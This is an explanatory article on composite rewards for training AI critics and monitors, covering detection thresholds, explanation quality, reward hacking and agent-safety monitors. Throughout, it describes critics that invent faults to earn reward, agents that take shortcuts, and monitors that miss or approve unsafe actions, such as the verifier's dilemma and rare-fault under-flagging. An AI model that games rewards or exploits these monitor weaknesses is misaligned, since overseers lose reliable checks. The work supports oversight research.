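# Composite rewards for AI critics and monitors: scoring detection, explanation, correction and calibration

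## What critic and monitor models are and how rewards train them

An oversight model is an AI model that checks another AI model's outputs or behaviour. A critic is an oversight model that judges a piece of work, such as a proof or a program, and writes feedback on it. A monitor watches another model's actions or reasoning and flags misbehaviour. A verifier decides whether a piece of work is correct, usually by giving it a score. The model they check is called the actor, and in some set-ups it revises its work after reading the feedback.

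Developers build these models because people cannot read everything language models produce and miss faults in what they do read. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a critic for summaries and found that people spotted about 50% more flaws with its help. That critic learned by imitating human-written critiques. Some critics still learn by imitation. *CriticGEC* (2026), a critic of Chinese grammar corrections, learns to reproduce reference critiques one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

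In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own critiques, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The model therefore learns to do whatever earns a high reward. A composite reward is a single reward that developers compute from several separately scored terms, for instance terms for finding a fault, explaining it, helping to fix it and stating an honest confidence.

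### What an oversight model receives and produces

Take a problem from school algebra: find the sum of all real solutions of √(x + 6) = x. An actor writes:

1. Square both sides: x + 6 = x².
2. Rearrange: x² − x − 6 = 0.
3. Factorise: (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0.
4. So x = 3 and x = −2 both solve the equation.
5. The sum is 1.

The fourth step is wrong. Squaring an equation can add false solutions, and −2 is one because the square root of −2 + 6 is 2, not −2. The answer should be just 3.

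A critic receives the problem and the solution, normally without the answer key. A good critique might read: "The solution is faulty. Step 4 accepts x = −2, but √4 is 2. Substitute both candidates into the original equation and drop any that fails. Confidence: 90%." It contains a verdict (whether the work is sound or faulty), a stated fault, a suggested fix and the critic's confidence that the verdict is right. Naming step 4 as the faulty step is called localisation.

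Working systems produce only some of these parts. CriticGPT, the code critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), takes a question and an answer and attaches comments to quoted passages of the answer. The proof verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) takes a problem, a proof and a marking scheme. It lists the issues it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or gaps, and 0 if there is a fatal flaw. Neither output includes a confidence estimate.

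A monitor's input looks more like a log. In *StepGuard* (2026), it consists of the user's request, the specifications of the tools the actor may use, and the history of actions and their results. The monitor classifies the actor's behaviour as safe or unsafe, indicates whether a source of risk is present and of what type, and can identify the unsafe step. Risk and verdict are separate outputs because an actor can encounter a risk and still behave safely, for example if it opens a file containing a planted instruction to email out passwords and ignores the instruction.

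The same monitor can judge a finished record or a single proposed action before it runs. According to *StepSafe* (2026), agent safety monitors have moved from judging finished records towards judging individual actions, and from untrained judges towards judges trained with reinforcement learning. Deployed monitors are rarely used alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a model-based reviewer as one of several layers, between probes of the actor's internal activations and an agent that investigates.

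### Four abilities that come apart

Each part of the critique requires a different ability. Detection means giving the right verdict. Explanation means naming a real fault that justifies the verdict. Correction means giving feedback that leads the actor to a correct revision. Calibration means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence.

A critic can have one of these and lack the next. It might write that the solution is faulty because step 3 should read (x − 6)(x + 1). The verdict is right, but the reason is false, since those brackets multiply out to x² − 5x − 6. Or it might correctly object to −2 in step 4 but advise the actor to change it to 2, and an actor who follows that advice gets 5. A critic could also write the good critique above but attach 99% confidence to it, as it does to everything it writes, when only 70% of its verdicts are right.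 Detecting that miscalibration requires looking at many critiques.

A critic could also get this solution corrected without finding any error, by ending every algebra review with "substitute your candidates into the original equation."

Experiments show the same separation. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models to say whether an answer had flaws and to write critiques of it, so what a model knew about a flaw should have been usable in both tasks. Critique quality did not clearly catch up with flaw detection as the models grew, which suggests that the models could detect flaws they did not describe. These were 2022 models trained by imitation, mostly on summaries. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a gap between detection and correction in maths critics trained with reinforcement learning. When the reward depended only on the actor's answers, the feedback became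 more helpful, but the critics got better at judging one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other. The abilities are not fully independent, though, since training on verdicts in the same study also seemed to make the feedback more useful.

### From a score to a better critic

Reinforcement learning on text repeats a short loop:

1. Give the critic a problem and a solution, and sample several different critiques.
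2. Score each critique.
3. Work out each critique's advantage: how much better it scored than some baseline.
4. Adjust the model so that critiques with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The size of the advantage sets the size of the push.

The common algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra network, the value model, to predict the reward, and clips updates that would move the model too far at once. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) needs no value model and compares each sample with the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average of the whole group and divides by the group's spread. For a group of outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

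Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

All three usually include a penalty for drifting far from a reference model, typically the one that training started from. CriticGPT used PPO, Critique-RL used RLOO and DeepSeekMath-V2 used GRPO. Cost explains some of the shift away from PPO, which can require four models in memory at once. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, also found that RLOO beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue, though they did not train critics. (Papers on PPO often call the value model a "critic". It predicts rewards and writes no feedback.)

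To apply the formula to the running example, suppose the critic samples four critiques of the flawed solution. One reward gives a point for the right verdict. Another gives one point each for the right verdict, identifying a real fault and proposing a fix that works.

| Critique | Verdict only: reward | Verdict only: advantage | Three terms: reward | Three terms: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
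| True fault, working fix | 1 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| True fault, bad fix | 1 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| Invented fault in step 3 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| "The solution is sound" | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

With the verdict-only reward, training reinforces the critique that invents a fault exactly as much as the one that identifies the true fault. Basic GRPO also gives every token of an output the same advantage, so the false sentence about step 3 becomes more likely along with the correct verdict. With three terms, the critique with the invented fault gets a reward below the group average, so training makes it less likely. A drawback of summing the terms is that critiques with equal totals get equal advantages, regardless of which terms the points came from.

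If all four critiques earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training can only reinforce what the critic already produces at least occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* reports a consistent result for a model that solves maths problems. Reinforcement learning made the majority-vote answer among many samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct.

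### Reward hacking, honest error and lack of ability

A critic that learns to invent faults because doing so raises its reward is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that fails the reward's purpose. Formal definitions compare the true reward, which measures what the designers care about, with the proxy reward, which is computed in training. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all possible randomised policies (a policy is the rule by which a model picks its outputs), this holds only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of the rewards is constant. Nearly any reward worth training on is therefore hackable in principle, and the practical concern is whether the model will learn to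 exploit it during training.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a threshold, counting a policy trained on the proxy as hacking only when its true reward falls below that of a base policy. This is stricter than ordinary usage. A critic that has learned to pad its reviews with invented faults might not count as hacking if it also finds more real faults than before, because it is better on balance. The looser definition is probably more useful for critics, because their verdicts can improve while their explanations get worse.

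Honest errors and lack of ability normally reduce a critic's reward, whereas reward hacking increases it. A critic might wrongly object to step 3 because it made a mistake multiplying out the brackets, or call the work sound because it can't recognise that squaring adds false solutions. But a single critique with an invented fault looks the same whether it came from a mistake or from a habit learned in training, so telling them apart requires looking at how the critic's behaviour changes during training.

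*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for that change in models that handle images and text by comparing each model with its version from before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacked responses were more common among samples whose reward had risen than among all samples. Training was therefore promoting the hacks, in addition to any weakness the models already had.

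A gap in test scores is a less clean measure of hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) showed coding agents some tests and kept others hidden. Both strong and weak models scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on the hidden ones. Some of that gap must reflect programs the weaker models could not have written properly. But the strongest models also had a gap, so lack of ability does not explain all of it.

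Developers also can't tell from the training log alone whether the rewarded responses are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this by comparing two cases with identical prompts, responses, rewards and updates. In one, every rewarded response is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. Any fixed alarm that uses only this record must give the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the rewarded critiques by another method.

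### Why one rating became several terms

McAleese and colleagues describe a problem with giving each critique a single rating. If one critique of a program correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another offers two minor quibbles and says nothing false, which one gets the higher rating depends on the rater's taste. They therefore asked raters to score separate attributes from 1 to 7: whether the critique left out any severe issue, whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. The scores showed a tradeoff, as models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The team used the separate scores to measure the quality of critiques, but the reward that trained CriticGPT still came from a model that predicted overall rankings.

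Later designs put separate terms into the reward itself, usually to fix a specific problem. Shao and colleagues first rewarded the verifier for giving the right score. They noticed that it could collect full reward on a flawed proof while listing issues that did not exist, so they added a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the named faults exist and justify the verdict. Xi and colleagues began with a refinement reward, which depends on whether the actor's revised answer is correct, and added a direct reward for correct verdicts when the critic's verdicts stayed poor. For monitors, *StepSafe* points out that one reward for a whole sequence of actions cannot distinguish the good decisions in it from the bad ones. Confidence can also have its own term, a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is best when the model reports its true probability.

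### Where the labels come from

Every reward term compares the critique with some reference, and answer keys are the easiest reference to obtain. In *Critique-RL*, a verdict earns its point if it agrees with a check of the actor's final answer, and the same check scores the revision. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) likewise used verified yes-or-no labels to train a small critic that catches misread table entries. But matching the key is weak evidence that the reasoning is right. If the actor had dropped −2 on the grounds that "solutions are never negative", its answer of 3 would match the key and the solution would be labeled sound.

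Experts can judge the reasoning itself. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. The mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and those grades became training data for the meta-verifier. This work is slow, and becomes slower as errors get subtler. Human raters can also reward an authoritative tone and tidy formatting regardless of content, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

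Developers can avoid having to find faults by planting them. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and to describe each one as if they had caught it in review. Raters who had a reference description agreed more with each other about which critique was better. For monitors, *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model to write transcripts of misbehaviour and record which messages contain the evidence, so that developers can check whether a monitor flagged the right messages. However, McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors models make naturally.

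The remaining source is another model's judgement. In the last two training rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2, models did all the labelling. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and further model calls checked every analysis that reported an issue. Each proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a perfect score of 1 if no analysis found a legitimate issue. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if every analysis misses a proof's flaws, the proof enters the next round of training with a perfect score.

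## Rewarding detection

Once developers have labels, they can reward a critic or monitor for reaching the right verdict. The rewards for each outcome determine how likely a fault must be before flagging it has a higher expected reward than not flagging it. Badly chosen rewards can produce a model that flags almost everything or almost nothing.

### Ways to score detection

The simplest score is exact match, which gives 1 if the verdict equals the label and 0 if it doesn't. The label can have more than two values. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor called TS-Guard to rate each tool call that an agent proposes as safe, controversial or unsafe. Exact match doesn't measure how wrong an answer is, so TS-Guard gets the same score for calling an unsafe action controversial as for calling it safe.

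A distance score gives partial credit. The proof verifier of Shao and colleagues predicts a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1 and earns

R = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score. Rating a fatally flawed proof 0.5 earns half credit, and rating it 1 earns nothing. One side effect is that the middle score becomes a good hedge. Suppose the verifier gives a proof a 40% chance of deserving 0, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 1. Predicting 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average, while predicting 0.5 earns 0.6, although 0.5 is the least likely score. Like exact match, this reward also pays in full for a right verdict with invented reasons.

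Developers can instead set a separate reward for each outcome: a hit (flagging faulty work), a false alarm (flagging sound work), a miss and a correct approval. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CRITIC-R1* for a critic of question-answering systems that look up documents before answering. Another language model supplied the reference verdicts.

| Critic's verdict | Payoff if the reference is "correct" | Payoff if the reference is "incorrect" | Payoff if the reference is "unsure" |
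|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Incorrect | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Unsure | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Xiao and colleagues penalize a false alarm more than three times as heavily as a miss, to stop the critic from triggering harmful edits to answers that were already correct.

A localisation reward is given for naming the place where the fault lies. The *CRITIC-R1* critic gets one reward for the right kind of place (the reasoning, a retrieved document or the final answer) and another for the right item, such as the third document. It gets neither if its verdict is wrong. In the algebra example, a reward like this would go to a critique that names step 4, but not to one that objects to step 3. A critic can still earn this reward by guessing. If most flawed solutions in the training data go wrong at the last step, a critic that always names the last step will get much of the reward.

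For work with several faults, the reward can measure coverage of a list of known ones. If the critique names h of the n listed faults, coverage is h/n. A critique that names every conceivable fault gets full coverage, so the reward also needs a penalty for wrong entries. *MedGuardBench* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for models that screen medication questions against a patient's profile. It combines the verdict, the named risk categories and several penalties, and gives priority to naming the right risks. The resulting models caught the largest share of unsafe cases, but a different training method gave more accurate verdicts. Coverage also depends on the list being complete, because a critic that finds a real but unlisted fault gets no credit for it and may be penalized for a wrong entry.

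### When flagging pays

Suppose a hit pays a, a false alarm costs b and silence pays nothing. If the probability of a fault is p, flagging earns on average

p·a − (1 − p)·b

This is above zero when

p > b / (a + b)

If the reward for a correct flag equals the penalty for a false alarm, flagging raises the expected score when the probability of a real problem is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% if the penalty is three times the reward, and falls to 10% if the reward is nine times the penalty.

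Rewards often score silence too. If a critic loses m for a miss and gains c for a correct approval, the threshold becomes (b + c) / (a + b + c + m). Exact match sets a and c to 1 and the others to 0, which gives 50%. The *CRITIC-R1* payoffs give 1.7/2.5, or 68%, so a critic that maximised this reward would approve an answer it considered 60% likely to be wrong. It would also never answer "unsure", because at the 68% threshold the other two verdicts each gain 0.02 on average while "unsure" loses 0.1, and away from the threshold one of the other two gains more. This remains true after allowing for cases where the reference verdict is itself "unsure". Xiao and colleagues meant the payoffs to leave room for abstaining, but the critic used "unsure" less often after training.

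Someone also has to check each flag, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) includes that effort in its rule for what OpenAI's code reviewer should post. A finding is worth posting if the expected saving from a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the finding plus the expected damage from a false alarm. If checking takes effort v, the threshold becomes (b + v) / (a + b). When checking takes more effort than catching the bug would save, the finding isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be correct. This may be true of a correct comment about a typo in a private research notebook.

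Basic GRPO can cancel the developer's choice of payoffs. It compares critiques of the same piece of work, so every critique in a group has the same correct label. Suppose four critiques assess a sound program and one raises a false alarm. If the penalty for a false alarm is 1, the rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0, and dividing by the group's spread gives the false alarm an advantage of −1.73. If the penalty is 3, the spread also triples, so the advantage is still −1.73. With only two possible rewards in each group, the threshold returns to 50% whatever a and b are. A third verdict or an additional reward term restores part of the difference between payoffs. RLOO keeps all of it because it subtracts a baseline without dividing by the spread. The *MedGuardBench* variant of GRPO also keeps all of it because it divides by the spread of the whole batch.

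### Rare faults make silence look accurate

Suppose 2% of an agent's transcripts contain misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 transcripts, it catches 18 of the 20 that contain misbehaviour and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. It therefore gets 18 + 931 = 949 verdicts right, an accuracy of 94.9%. A monitor that never flags anything gets 980 right, an accuracy of 98%, so a reward based on accuracy alone would give it the higher score.

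The working monitor raises 67 flags, of which 18 (about 27%) are correct. If each hit adds a to its reward and each false alarm subtracts b, its total reward is 18a − 49b. This is higher than the reward for never flagging anything only if a is more than about 2.7 times b.

On real benchmarks, too, a reward for accuracy can favour a model that misses nearly all the unsafe tool calls. One of the test sets in *ToolSafe* has 868 safe calls and 352 unsafe ones. Qwen3Guard, a model built for moderating chat, caught 1.7% of the unsafe calls and still had an accuracy of 70.6%. GPT-4o caught all of them but had an accuracy of only 55.7%, which means it wrongly flagged about 62% of the safe calls.

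A common remedy is to train on a balanced set, with equal numbers of faulty and sound examples. Here is how the two monitors from the example compare under each mix:

| | Accuracy, 2% faulty | Flags that are right, 2% faulty | Accuracy, 50% faulty | Flags that are right, 50% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working monitor | 94.9% | 27% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Never flags | 98% | none raised | 50% | none raised |

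On the balanced set, a monitor that never flags anything scores only 50%, so training favours detection. The model also sees faults often enough to learn from them. But faults are rare again in deployment, so the share of flags that are correct drops from 95% to 27%, even though the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

The learned threshold is also wrong for deployment. When training uses a balanced set, with equal rewards and penalties for both classes, the best policy is to flag whenever the evidence is more likely to appear in a faulty transcript than in a sound one. When sound transcripts outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, the evidence must be more than 49 times as likely to appear in a faulty transcript before a fault is the more likely explanation. Developers could penalise false alarms 49 times as heavily in training, or raise the threshold afterwards if the monitor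 attaches a usable confidence to its verdict. Both fixes require the real fault rate, which developers rarely know.

Deployment figures suggest that the rate can be very low. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it works freely. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the model denied 7. The denials were not confirmed as faults, so the true rate could be higher or lower. By contrast, only 38% of the examples that Mou and colleagues used to train TS-Guard were safe.

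Trębacz and colleagues report two figures for the reviewer because real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test on. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in real traffic and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

Another problem is that the faults in a balanced set are usually artificial, so the monitor may learn some accidental feature of them. If every example involving file deletion is unsafe, the monitor can learn to flag every file deletion. The training data for *StepGuard* come in groups designed to prevent this. Each group has one unsafe run, two safe runs identical to it up to the risky step, and a harmless run that uses the same tools. Adding the harmless runs raised F1 (a score that combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share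 of flags that are right) from 69.2 to 75.2 on one benchmark.

Skill at detecting synthetic faults seems to carry over to more realistic settings to some extent. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, the monitor prompts that did best on synthetic transcripts generally also did better in more realistic settings. But for one of the two synthetic datasets, the top-ranked prompt did slightly worse on the realistic test than the median prompt, though the difference was within the margin of error.

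### The verifier's dilemma

So far checking has cost the monitor nothing. If it does have a cost, rare faults cause a further problem, which Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, describe for blockchains, where participants earn fees for checking each other's work. They credit the name "verifier's dilemma" to Luu and colleagues (2015). The argument runs as follows:

1. If the system deters cheating, no rational participant cheats.
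2. If nobody cheats and checking costs something, a verifier does best by reporting "success" without looking.
3. If no verifier looks, nothing deters cheating any more.

One proof shows that no payment scheme can make honest work and honest checking a stable pair of fixed strategies if checking has a cost, honest work always passes, and the only possible reports are "success" and "fail".

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, calculate when laziness wins for verifiers who check that someone trained a neural network as promised. Let c be the cost of re-running one stage of the training, v₊ the largest reward for catching a cheat and v₀ the expected reward when the work passes. Approving unread is strictly the best policy if the share of cheats is below

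c / (v₊ − v₀)

If checking takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of reward, and catching a cheat earns 20 units more than passing the work, a monitor does better on average by not checking when the cheating rate is below 5%. At a rate of 2%, the difference would have to exceed 50 units to make checking worthwhile. Raising the reward only lowers the threshold, since any fixed reward becomes too small once cheats are rare enough.

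The remedy is to plant irregularities for the verifier to find. In their protocol, the trainer secretly runs some stages with a different random seed, and the verifier earns a reward for each of these "flags" it reports. There are two types of flag, and the penalty for reporting the wrong type is larger than the reward for a correct report. Otherwise, a verifier could label every irregular stage a flag without examining it further.

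Neither study involved language models, but the same arithmetic applies whenever checking reduces a critic's reward. A penalty on long outputs does this, because checking a proof line by line takes more tokens than writing "the proof is correct". Even without such a penalty, careful checking gets little reinforcement when faults are rare. If the work is sound, a critic earns full reward for approving it whether it checked every line or none. When all the sampled critiques approve, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

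### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) is the best-known critic trained on planted faults. It was based on GPT-4 and reviewed short pieces of code, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. However, later critics face the same trade-off between finding faults and inventing them. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug, and rated them on the attributes described earlier.

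McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests on both planted and natural bugs. They also tested whether models could tell code with planted bugs from unaltered code. Small models struggled, but larger models did steadily better, so a strong critic might learn to recognise tampering instead of bugs.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each example. The preference figure is weaker evidence of detection, since style affects which critique people prefer. CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it raised a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the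 problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked such answers down to a similar degree 6% of the time.

Longer critiques caught more bugs and also contained more invented ones and more nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off after training, with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

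reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Each quoted passage carries a comment, so the length modifier adds a fixed amount to a critique's score for each comment. If a critique with three comments scores 1.0 before this addition and one with four scores 0.9, the longer critique ranks higher whenever the modifier is above 0.1. The four settings tested gave averages of two to five quoted passages. Without the search, CriticGPT's comments were right much more often than those of the standard ChatGPT model, but its critiques could be less complete on natural bugs. ChatGPT had also received more training, which may account for part of the gap.

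McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best. Finding out would have meant training a separate coding model on the feedback from each one, which was too expensive. But they found that people working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone at the same level of completeness.

### Flagging too much and flagging too little

A model can raise its detection reward by moving its flagging threshold, without getting any better at telling faulty work from sound work. Over-flagging raises the reward when it counts hits and the penalty for false alarms is too small. Under-flagging raises it when most of the work is sound or the penalty for false alarms is very large.

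Signal detection theory offers a rough test for this. It defines sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a bell curve. If the model's suspicion of faulty work and of sound work follows two bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same. A higher d′ means that the model has become better at telling the two apart.

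Training in *CRITIC-R1* mostly raised the critic's threshold for flagging an answer. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, false alarms fell from 12.9% to 4.6% of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers caught also fell, from 33.1% to 17.7%. The critic's ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones, measured by d′, barely improved, from about 0.69 to 0.76. Xiao and colleagues argue that a miss does less harm than a false alarm when the actor revises its answer after each flag. That is reasonable for question answering, where a miss leaves the answer no worse than it was, but it would be a poor rule for a monitor meant to stop an agent from leaking passwords.

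Trębacz and colleagues also put precision (the share of flags that are right) ahead of recall (the share of faults caught) when people read the code reviews, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Code authors made changes in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. When training code-writing models, they accept lower precision in exchange for higher recall, because errors that an automated check misses earn reward. They therefore advise against using the same verifier for both jobs. Letting the reviewer read the whole codebase and run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

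Agent monitors can miss most unsafe actions or flag most safe ones. *StepGuard* reports that the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B-Instruct judged 98.9% of safe actions correctly but only 22.2% of unsafe ones, while AgentDoG, a safety monitor built on the same model, judged 26.5% of safe actions and 98.8% of unsafe ones correctly. Their d′ values are close, at about 1.5 and 1.6, so the safety training seems to have changed how readily the model flags actions much more than how well it distinguishes safe from unsafe ones.

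A monitor's setup can matter as much as its underlying model. *OSGuard* (2026) tested two monitors built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for overseeing computer-use agents. DeAction, a published system, caught only 21% of unsafe actions, though 82% of its unsafe verdicts were correct. A plain prompted monitor caught 48%, and 77% of its unsafe verdicts were correct.

### Monitors of agents trained by reinforcement learning

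Researchers have published little on training agent monitors with reinforcement learning. TS-Guard and *StepGuard*, both from 2026, are among the few with a fully specified reward, and both base that reward on matching labels.

TS-Guard labels whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to a third-party attack, and how safe the action is. Its reward starts at 1 and drops by a third for each wrong label, so it can earn two thirds of the reward with the wrong safety verdict. But Mou and colleagues found that this reward gave better F1 and fewer false alarms than rewarding the safety verdict alone. On the test set where GPT-4o flagged most of the safe calls, TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls with an overall accuracy of 91.7%. The result is more convincing because the training data came from different sources or task domains than the test data.

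*StepGuard* pays half the reward for the right verdict and the other half for naming the right type of risk, but only if the verdict is also right:

r = 0.5 × [verdict right] + 0.5 × [verdict right and risk type right]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The reward pays nothing for naming the unsafe step.

The *StepGuard* model flagged too many actions after initial imitation training, and ordinary GRPO only partly corrected this. Zheng, Li and colleagues therefore developed Balance-GRPO, which measures the monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe actions in every training batch. If the gap between the two accuracies is far enough from a chosen target, the method enlarges the updates for whichever class is doing worse. It also gives more weight to the rarer class. The method applies these weights after GRPO has divided by the group's spread, so they don't cancel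 out. The last column of this table is calculated from the two accuracy columns.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on safe actions | Accuracy on unsafe actions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.7% | 69.3% | 91.1% | 1.85 |
| More safe examples | 81.4% | 84.5% | 76.2% | 1.73 |
| GRPO | 81.5% | 75.3% | 88.3% | 1.87 |
| GRPO with fixed class weights | 81.8% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 1.81 |
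| Balance-GRPO | 82.2% | 78.4% | 86.4% | 1.88 |

The four methods that go beyond imitation differ by less than one point in overall accuracy, but by as much as 12 points in the share of unsafe actions they catch. The d′ values hardly change either, which suggests that reinforcement learning mainly adjusted the threshold here. The adjustment was still useful when the monitor guarded a working agent. Compared with GRPO, Balance-GRPO raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 85.3% to 90.7% on one benchmark and from 60.0% to 66.7% on another, while the success rate of attacks rose by only 0.3 points on each.

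Equal accuracy on both classes may not be the right target for deployment. If 2% of actions were unsafe and the accuracies in the table held, only about 7.5% of the Balance-GRPO monitor's flags would be correct. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than these benchmarks, so the real share should be higher, but false alarms would still be a problem because unsafe actions are rare. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests with benign counterparts, the monitor cut the agent's score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of benign tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. The evaluations did not include attackers who adapt to the monitor.

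Developers must also decide what counts as a fault. *HackTrace* (2026) describes a detector that uses coding agents' internal activations to spot when they take shortcuts. It was trained directly on labels, without reinforcement learning, and those labels had to mark attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeeded. The same choice affects a detection reward. If a failed attempt to cheat is labelled "safe", the reward penalizes a monitor for a false alarm when it correctly flags the attempt.

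## Rewarding explanation

A critic can reach the right verdict but give a false reason, and the reason often matters more to whoever acts on the critique. A programmer told only that a function is faulty still has to find the bug, and one told about a bug that doesn't exist may break working code. Developers therefore reward the explanation as well, which requires them to define a good explanation.

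### Four things to ask of an explanation

An explanation is true if the fault it names exists, and sufficient if that fault is serious enough to justify the verdict. It identifies the main fault if that fault matters most, and the actual cause if that fault led the critic to its verdict.

To see how these differ, suppose the actor in the algebra example makes a second mistake in step 5 and writes that 3 and −2 add up to 2. Each of these critiques calls the solution faulty, which is correct:

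| Stated fault | True? | Sufficient? | Main fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 should read (x − 6)(x + 1) | No | No | No |
| Step 2 does not explain the rearrangement | Yes | No | No |
| Step 5 adds 3 and −2 wrongly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Step 4 accepts x = −2, which fails in the original equation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An actor that fixes only the addition gets 1, and the right answer is 3.

The table has no column for what caused the critic's verdict, because the cause can't be determined from the critique's text. A critic might have learned from its training data that solutions with two roots are usually wrong, answered "faulty" for that reason, and then looked for something to object to. If it picked step 4, its critique could match, word for word, one from a critic that had checked both roots. One way to tell the two apart is to repair the work and run the critic again. If it still answers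 "faulty", the fault it named was probably not the cause. This test requires an extra run and a repaired solution for every critique, and most rewards test only for truth, sufficiency and the main fault. Leaving out the cause does little harm to the critique being scored, but a critic that relies on a shortcut will make mistakes on new work where the shortcut fails.

### Why a right verdict is weak evidence of a right reason

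Suppose a critic finds the real fault with probability q, and otherwise guesses among k equally likely answers. The share of its right answers that rest on a real fault is

q / (q + (1 − q)/k)

If q is 0.5 and there are two possible verdicts, this share is two thirds, and the other third of right verdicts are lucky guesses. If the answer is instead a number with 1,000 equally likely values, the share rises to 99.9%.

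Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, looked for this effect in critics that read two answers to the same prompt, write a critique of them and pick the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's critique with a human one from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explained their preferences. Among correct preferences, the critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small open model trained as a judge. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on a set of maths problems with final answers.

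In one example, the prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. The critic picks the right answer and praises its structure, but adds that both answers are factually correct. The human annotator had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

These percentages probably overstate the problem a little. A critique counted as "flawed" if it did not match the annotator's main reasons, but two sensible people can prefer the same answer for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out best, but it graded its own critiques. All three models date from 2025.

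The result for maths problems does not apply to critics of maths, because a critic of proofs has only two or three verdicts to choose from, however many answers the original problem allows. Shao and colleagues also trust final answers less than Wang's team does. They point out that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs.

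### Scoring critiques against human ones

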